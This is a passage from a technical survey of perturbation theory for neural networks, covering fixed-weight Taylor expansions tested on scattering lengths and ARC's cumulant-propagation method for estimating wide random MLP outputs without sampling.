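| Bordelon and Pehlevan | nearly fixed NTK (γ = 0.05) | one hidden ReLU layer, 10 points | 100 | variance of errors well predicted |
| Bordelon and Pehlevan | feature-learning limit | one hidden tanh layer, 1 point | 256 | variances well predicted |
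| Bordelon and Pehlevan | feature-learning limit | six-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | varied | 1/n trend, with 1/n² visible below about 100 |
| Zavatone-Veth and colleagues | Gaussian process posterior | two hidden linear layers, 5,000 MNIST images | varied | kernels match, slight deviations when narrow |

The closed formula is correct in the small examples where one can check it, but the tests that start from a fixed NTK used at most 20 training examples. The hope of identifying the learned functions therefore rests on the form of the solution, not on successful predictions for real tasks. That form also depends on the optimiser and the targets, so the architecture alone does not determine the set of functions.

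A small depth-to-width ratio L/n is a good reason to stop at first order for untrained networks, but it cannot by itself establish that the first-order theory applies to trained ones. Supporters point to the small ratios common in practice. After training, however, the size of the corrections also depends on the targets and the data. The network of width 128 that Wenger and colleagues studied departs clearly from its infinite-width limit at a ratio of 0.02. This does not refute the first-order theory, because nobody has calculated its prediction for that network.

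Supporters also note that networks with the older scaling can keep learning features as they widen if their depth grows in proportion, but the variation between networks then grows too. For a deep linear network with a target of 1, first-order theory predicts that training changes the NTK by 41 per cent when L/n is about 1.2. At that ratio, the predicted standard deviation of the initial NTK exceeds its mean. In the mean-field network, γ = 1 gives the same change, and the final NTK varies by only 5 per cent at a width of 100. Strong feature learning is therefore compatible with small differences between networks, but not when it is achieved by increasing depth in proportion to width.

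The critics' case is strongest for networks in the µP scaling, where features change by a fixed amount at any width. In other scalings, the strength of their case depends on how much the kernel changes during training. The tenfold difference in error between the trained and untrained kernels of the materials network suggests that the kernel changed a lot, but this result comes from a single task, with no test of how the change depends on width.

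The older expansion still has one practical advantage, which is that it gives explicit formulas in terms of Gaussian averages. The feature-learning limit of a nonlinear network generally requires a numerical solution before one can calculate corrections. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count both limits among the field's useful simplifications. Measuring a given network's NTK before and after training at two or three widths takes little computation and helps one choose between them.

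## Expanding one given network instead of an average over networks

Most of the calculations so far fix the input and let the weights vary. A trained network poses the opposite problem, because its weights are fixed and its input varies. The network

f(x) = max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁)

shows the difference. If we fix x and draw the weights at random, the average output is zero. If we keep these weights and draw x₁ and x₂ as independent standard Gaussians, the two neurons contribute 5/√(2π) and −2/√(2π), and the average output is about 1.20. Only calculations with fixed weights describe a particular trained function. One can expand such a function around a single input, or calculate its average over many inputs.

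### Taylor coefficients from trees

In *Neural Network Perturbation Theory and its Application to the Born Series*, Kaspschak and Meißner (2020) give diagram rules for the derivatives of one network's output with respect to its input. The diagrams contain the network's own weights, so they are exact at any width. The small parameter is the distance from the expansion point, rather than 1/n.

By the chain rule, the first derivative with respect to x_k is a sum over all paths from x_k to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, times a factor σ′(z) for every neuron it passes through. In a second derivative, two paths, one from each input, meet at some neuron and continue as one. That neuron contributes σ″ instead of σ′, and the derivative is a sum over all such paths and meeting points. In a third derivative, three paths either meet at one neuron, which contributes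 σ‴, or two meet first and the third joins them at a later neuron, with a factor σ″ at each of the two meeting points.

Kaspschak and Meißner use "propagator" for a weight times a derivative of σ, and "vertex" for a sum over paths from one input. The loops in the earlier diagrams came from pairing random weights. Here the weights are fixed, so the diagrams are always trees.

A small network with two hidden layers illustrates the rule. Let σ(z) = z + z², so that σ′(0) = 1 and σ″(0) = 2. The first layer has preactivations u₁ = x₁ + x₂ and u₂ = x₁ − x₂, the second has z = 2σ(u₁) + σ(u₂), and the output is f = σ(z). At x = 0, the derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ has two parts:

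- The paths meet at z. The paths from x₁ sum to 2 + 1 = 3 and those from x₂ to 2 − 1 = 1. With σ″ = 2, the contribution is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6.
- The paths meet in the first layer. Meeting at u₁ gives 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 4, and meeting at u₂ gives 1 × 2 × 1 × (−1) = −2, for a total of 2.

The derivative is therefore 8. Multiplying out gives the same answer. Since z = 3x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂², the coefficient of x₁x₂ in z + z² is 2 + 6 = 8.

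### A test on scattering lengths

Kaspschak and Meißner applied the method to a problem from quantum physics whose Taylor series is known. The scattering length a₀ is a number that determines how a short-range potential deflects very slow particles. For a weak potential U(r) that vanishes beyond r = 1, the Born series expands it in powers of U:

a₀ = ∫ r² U(r) dr − ∫∫ r₁r₂ min(r₁, r₂) U(r₁)U(r₂) dr₁dr₂ + …

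If a network receives U as a list of 32 samples, this becomes a Taylor series in the 32 inputs, and the first-order coefficient of sample k should be k²/32³. *Visualizing Neural Network Developing Perturbation Theory* (2018) had trained networks on the same task, and according to Kaspschak and Meißner, the first-layer weights of those networks followed the same k² pattern.

They trained 100 networks with GELU activations, 3 to 10 layers and 16 to 256 neurons per hidden layer. The 30,000 training potentials were attractive but too shallow to bind a particle, with scattering lengths between −1 and 0. On new potentials, the average of the networks' predictions was off by only 0.15 per cent.

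The first derivatives at U = 0 followed the expected αk² pattern, with a fitted α of (2.83 ± 0.17) × 10⁻⁵ compared with an expected 3.05 × 10⁻⁵. Part of the gap may come from the sampling. If sample k represents the potential between (k − 1)/32 and k/32, the exact coefficient is (k² − k + ⅓)/32³, and fitting αk² to this gives 2.94 × 10⁻⁵.

The second derivatives were much worse. They roughly followed the second-order Born term but were noisy and had very large values in one corner of the table. Kaspschak and Meißner attribute this to each second-order coefficient being about a thousand times smaller than a first-order one. However, there are 1,024 second-order terms and only 32 first-order ones, so the two sums can be comparable.

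For a square well with U = −g for r < 1, the exact scattering length is 1 − tan(√g)/√g, which expands to −g/3 − 2g²/15 − …. At g = 1, the exact value is −0.557, but the first-order term gives only −0.333. Networks that are accurate to 0.15 per cent must therefore have learned a good deal beyond the linear term. Even so, accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate derivatives. The noise more likely arises because each second derivative has little effect on the predictions, so training constrains only certain combinations of them.

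To improve the second derivatives, Kaspschak and Meißner subtracted the learned constant and linear terms from the targets and trained new networks on the remainder. The new networks' second derivatives were much less noisy and closer to the Born pattern, apart from a spurious line along the diagonal. The fitted coefficient was (−2.25 ± 1.63) × 10⁻⁸, compared with an expected −2.98 × 10⁻⁸. The uncertainty is almost three quarters of the fitted value, so the pattern is better evidence than the coefficient.

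Combining the first networks' linear term with the second networks' quadratic term gave an approximation accurate to within 3 per cent for potentials of size ‖U‖ up to about 1. If ‖U‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of samples, a square well of this size has a depth of only 0.18 and a scattering length of −0.06, so the approximation covers a small part of the training range. Because the two terms come from different networks, the result approximates the scattering length but does not describe any one trained function.

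### Where a Taylor series in the input fails

Some expansions fail because of the target function. The scattering length of a square well, for example, becomes infinite at g = π²/4, or about 2.47, where the well first binds a particle. Its Born series diverges beyond this depth, no matter which network one fits to it.

Others come from the activation function. The series for tanh(wx) around zero converges only for |x| < π/(2w), so larger weights make it converge over a smaller range of x. Even where a series converges, its first few terms may be of little use. For instance, the output of the very wide random tanh network with 100 layers has ripples about 0.5 wide, and a quadratic approximation cannot follow the output across several ripples.

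For ReLU, the series contains only a constant and a linear term. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals |x|, but its expansion around x = 1 is x, which is wrong for every negative x. Without biases, all first-layer kinks pass through the origin, so the expansion around U = 0 in the scattering test would not exist. Kaspschak and Meißner chose GELU because it is smooth, but they warn that its high derivatives are unstable. GELU's second derivative at zero is 0.80, and its tenth is about 419.

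Averaging over inputs removes the difficulty with kinks. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at its kink, so all its curvature is concentrated there. Its average curvature over a standard Gaussian preactivation is finite and equals the Gaussian density at the kink, 0.399. A Hermite expansion is built from such averages, so it works for ReLU.

### Estimating the average output from the weights

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use Hermite expansions to find a network's average output over Gaussian inputs. (An MLP is a fully connected network.) The usual method is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs many random inputs through the network and averages the outputs. Their algorithm reads the weights and runs no inputs at all. It passes a description of the activations' distribution from layer to layer, which they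 call cumulant propagation. The version that tracks means and covariances works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0 and the identity as their covariance matrix.
2. Apply the next layer's weights. The means μ become Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. Treat each preactivation as a Gaussian with mean μ_i and variance Σ_ii, and calculate the averages of σ, σ² and σ′.
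4. Use the averages of σ and σ² to find the mean and variance of each activation. For the covariance of two different neurons, multiply Σ_ij by the average of σ′ for each.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, then apply the output weights to the means.

With one hidden layer, the result is exact because the preactivations are exactly Gaussian. For the network at the start of this section, it gives 1.20. The covariance in step 4, however, is only approximate. In this network, the two preactivations have covariance 3 and σ′ averages ½ for each, so step 4 gives 0.75, while the exact covariance of the activations is 0.898. Including the next Hermite term would raise the estimate to 0.893. The omitted terms are large here because the preactivations have a correlation of 0.6. In a wide random network, correlations are typically of order 1/√n, so the omitted terms are much smaller.

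More accurate versions track all cumulants up to some order k. Odd cumulants, which vanish in an average over networks, do not vanish when the weights are fixed, so the third cumulant is the first correction to the Gaussian description. Wu and colleagues use diagrams to calculate how cumulants pass through the activation function. Each neuron in a diagram contributes a Hermite coefficient, and cumulants connect the neurons. They leave out any line that joins a neuron to itself, because the Hermite coefficient already includes the neuron's variance. Banta and colleagues excluded certain pairings for the same reason.

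When a neuron appears more than once in a cumulant, cutting off the Hermite expansion leaves an error that does not shrink as n grows, because a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore also expand powers of σ, which generalises the exact variance in step 4. For odd k, they track one extra number that summarises the cumulants of order k + 1. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width.

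### Error, cost and the role of width

Preactivations come closer to a Gaussian over random inputs as the width n grows, just as they do over random weights. At fixed depth, the mean squared error of the order-k algorithm, averaged over random networks, falls as 1/n^k. The basic version takes time proportional to n^(k+1). For k of 3 or more, storing the cumulants in compressed form reduces this to n^k.

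Sampling needs n^k inputs to reach the same error, and each input takes about n² operations, so the total is about n^(k+2) operations. Wu and colleagues guarantee a speedup of only a factor of n, because the guarantee also has to cover target errors between two values of k. Their proof assumes a fixed depth, a polynomial activation function and a target mean squared error of at most order 1/n².

They tested the method on random ReLU networks with C_W = 2. At a width of 256, the compressed versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version was worse than sampling. The comparison counts arithmetic operations. In running time, the unoptimised code is often slower than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges. (ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is the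 AI safety group where Wu and colleagues did this work.)

The method's main weakness is depth: Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error grows as (L/n)^k, and their measurements roughly agree, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up a contest to find better methods for random networks. The first main phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, a depth-to-width ratio of 0.125. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling.

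*A technique census of Phase 1*, which a participant compiled with the help of a language model, reports that the gain from the third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. It does not state the baseline. For the second phase, the organisers chose a width of 1,024 and 16 layers, which lowers the ratio of depth to width to 0.016. Before that phase closed, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that a third-order cumulant method was in about tenth place.

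The method has a larger advantage for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, which turns the average into a probability. With the compute needed for about 5,700 samples, the third-order version estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/5,700 with a relative error below 30 per cent. That many samples would usually include no such event. ARC is interested in the problem because an AI system might behave dangerously in situations too rare for testing to find.

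### How far this works for trained weights

The guarantees hold for random weights, and Wu and colleagues tried the method on changing weights only once. They trained a "student" network with four hidden layers of 8 neurons each to imitate a random "teacher" network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons each. They treated the two as one larger network with a shared input, used the second-order algorithm to estimate the average squared difference between the outputs, and adjusted the student's weights to reduce it.

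The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent using similar compute. One possible reason is that the algorithm is accurate only for random networks. Another is that its errors are systematic and can accumulate over many steps, while sampling errors tend to average out. Wu and colleagues also cite Fischer and colleagues, who had earlier used second-order propagation to train small networks on data such as MNIST.

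Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that keeps only the lowest orders would miss them. ARC suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which cumulants to track and updating this advice at each training step. This is still a plan. ARC describes estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models", and one of its researchers writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using learned structure in this way.

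### Effective features as objects for interpretation

The first-order theory describes a trained network as a regression on features that change during training. Some supporters of the theory think these "effective features" might be more natural to interpret than individual neurons. Interpretability researchers often examine neurons, but a meaningful property of the data need not correspond to one neuron.

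Each parameter has one effective feature, the derivative of the output with respect to that parameter, which backpropagation can calculate for any trained network. The effective features of the output weights are the activations of the last hidden layer, up to a constant factor. For a weight between neuron j in one hidden layer and neuron i in the next, the effective feature is the activation of j times the derivative of the output with respect to the preactivation of i. Two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each therefore have a million such features between them, but every one is the product of one of 1,000 activations and one of 1,000 derivatives.

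A single effective feature also explains very little. With the NTK scaling, training changes each weight between two hidden layers by an amount of order 1/n, and its feature is also of order 1/n, so the contribution to the output is of order 1/n². Only the sum over all n² weights is noticeable. One would have to interpret combinations of features, and the theory does not single out any feature as a starting point, because its predictions depend on sums over all parameters, such as the NTK. Rotating the parameters changes every feature but leaves these sums the same. The eigenvectors of the trained NTK, which do not depend on such rotations, seem more promising.

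The regression description also treats all features alike, while much interpretability research is about how later layers combine the features of earlier ones. The description is good only where the first-order theory is accurate.

A first test could use a small network trained on a task with a known structure. One would check that first-order theory predicts the network's outputs on new inputs, then look for combinations of effective features that match the structure better than neurons do. Undoing the corresponding weight changes should remove the matching part of the output. The experiment with materials data comes closest to this, but it tested only the trained NTK, which sums over all features. Nobody appears to have tested whether individual features or combinations of them are easier to interpret than neurons.
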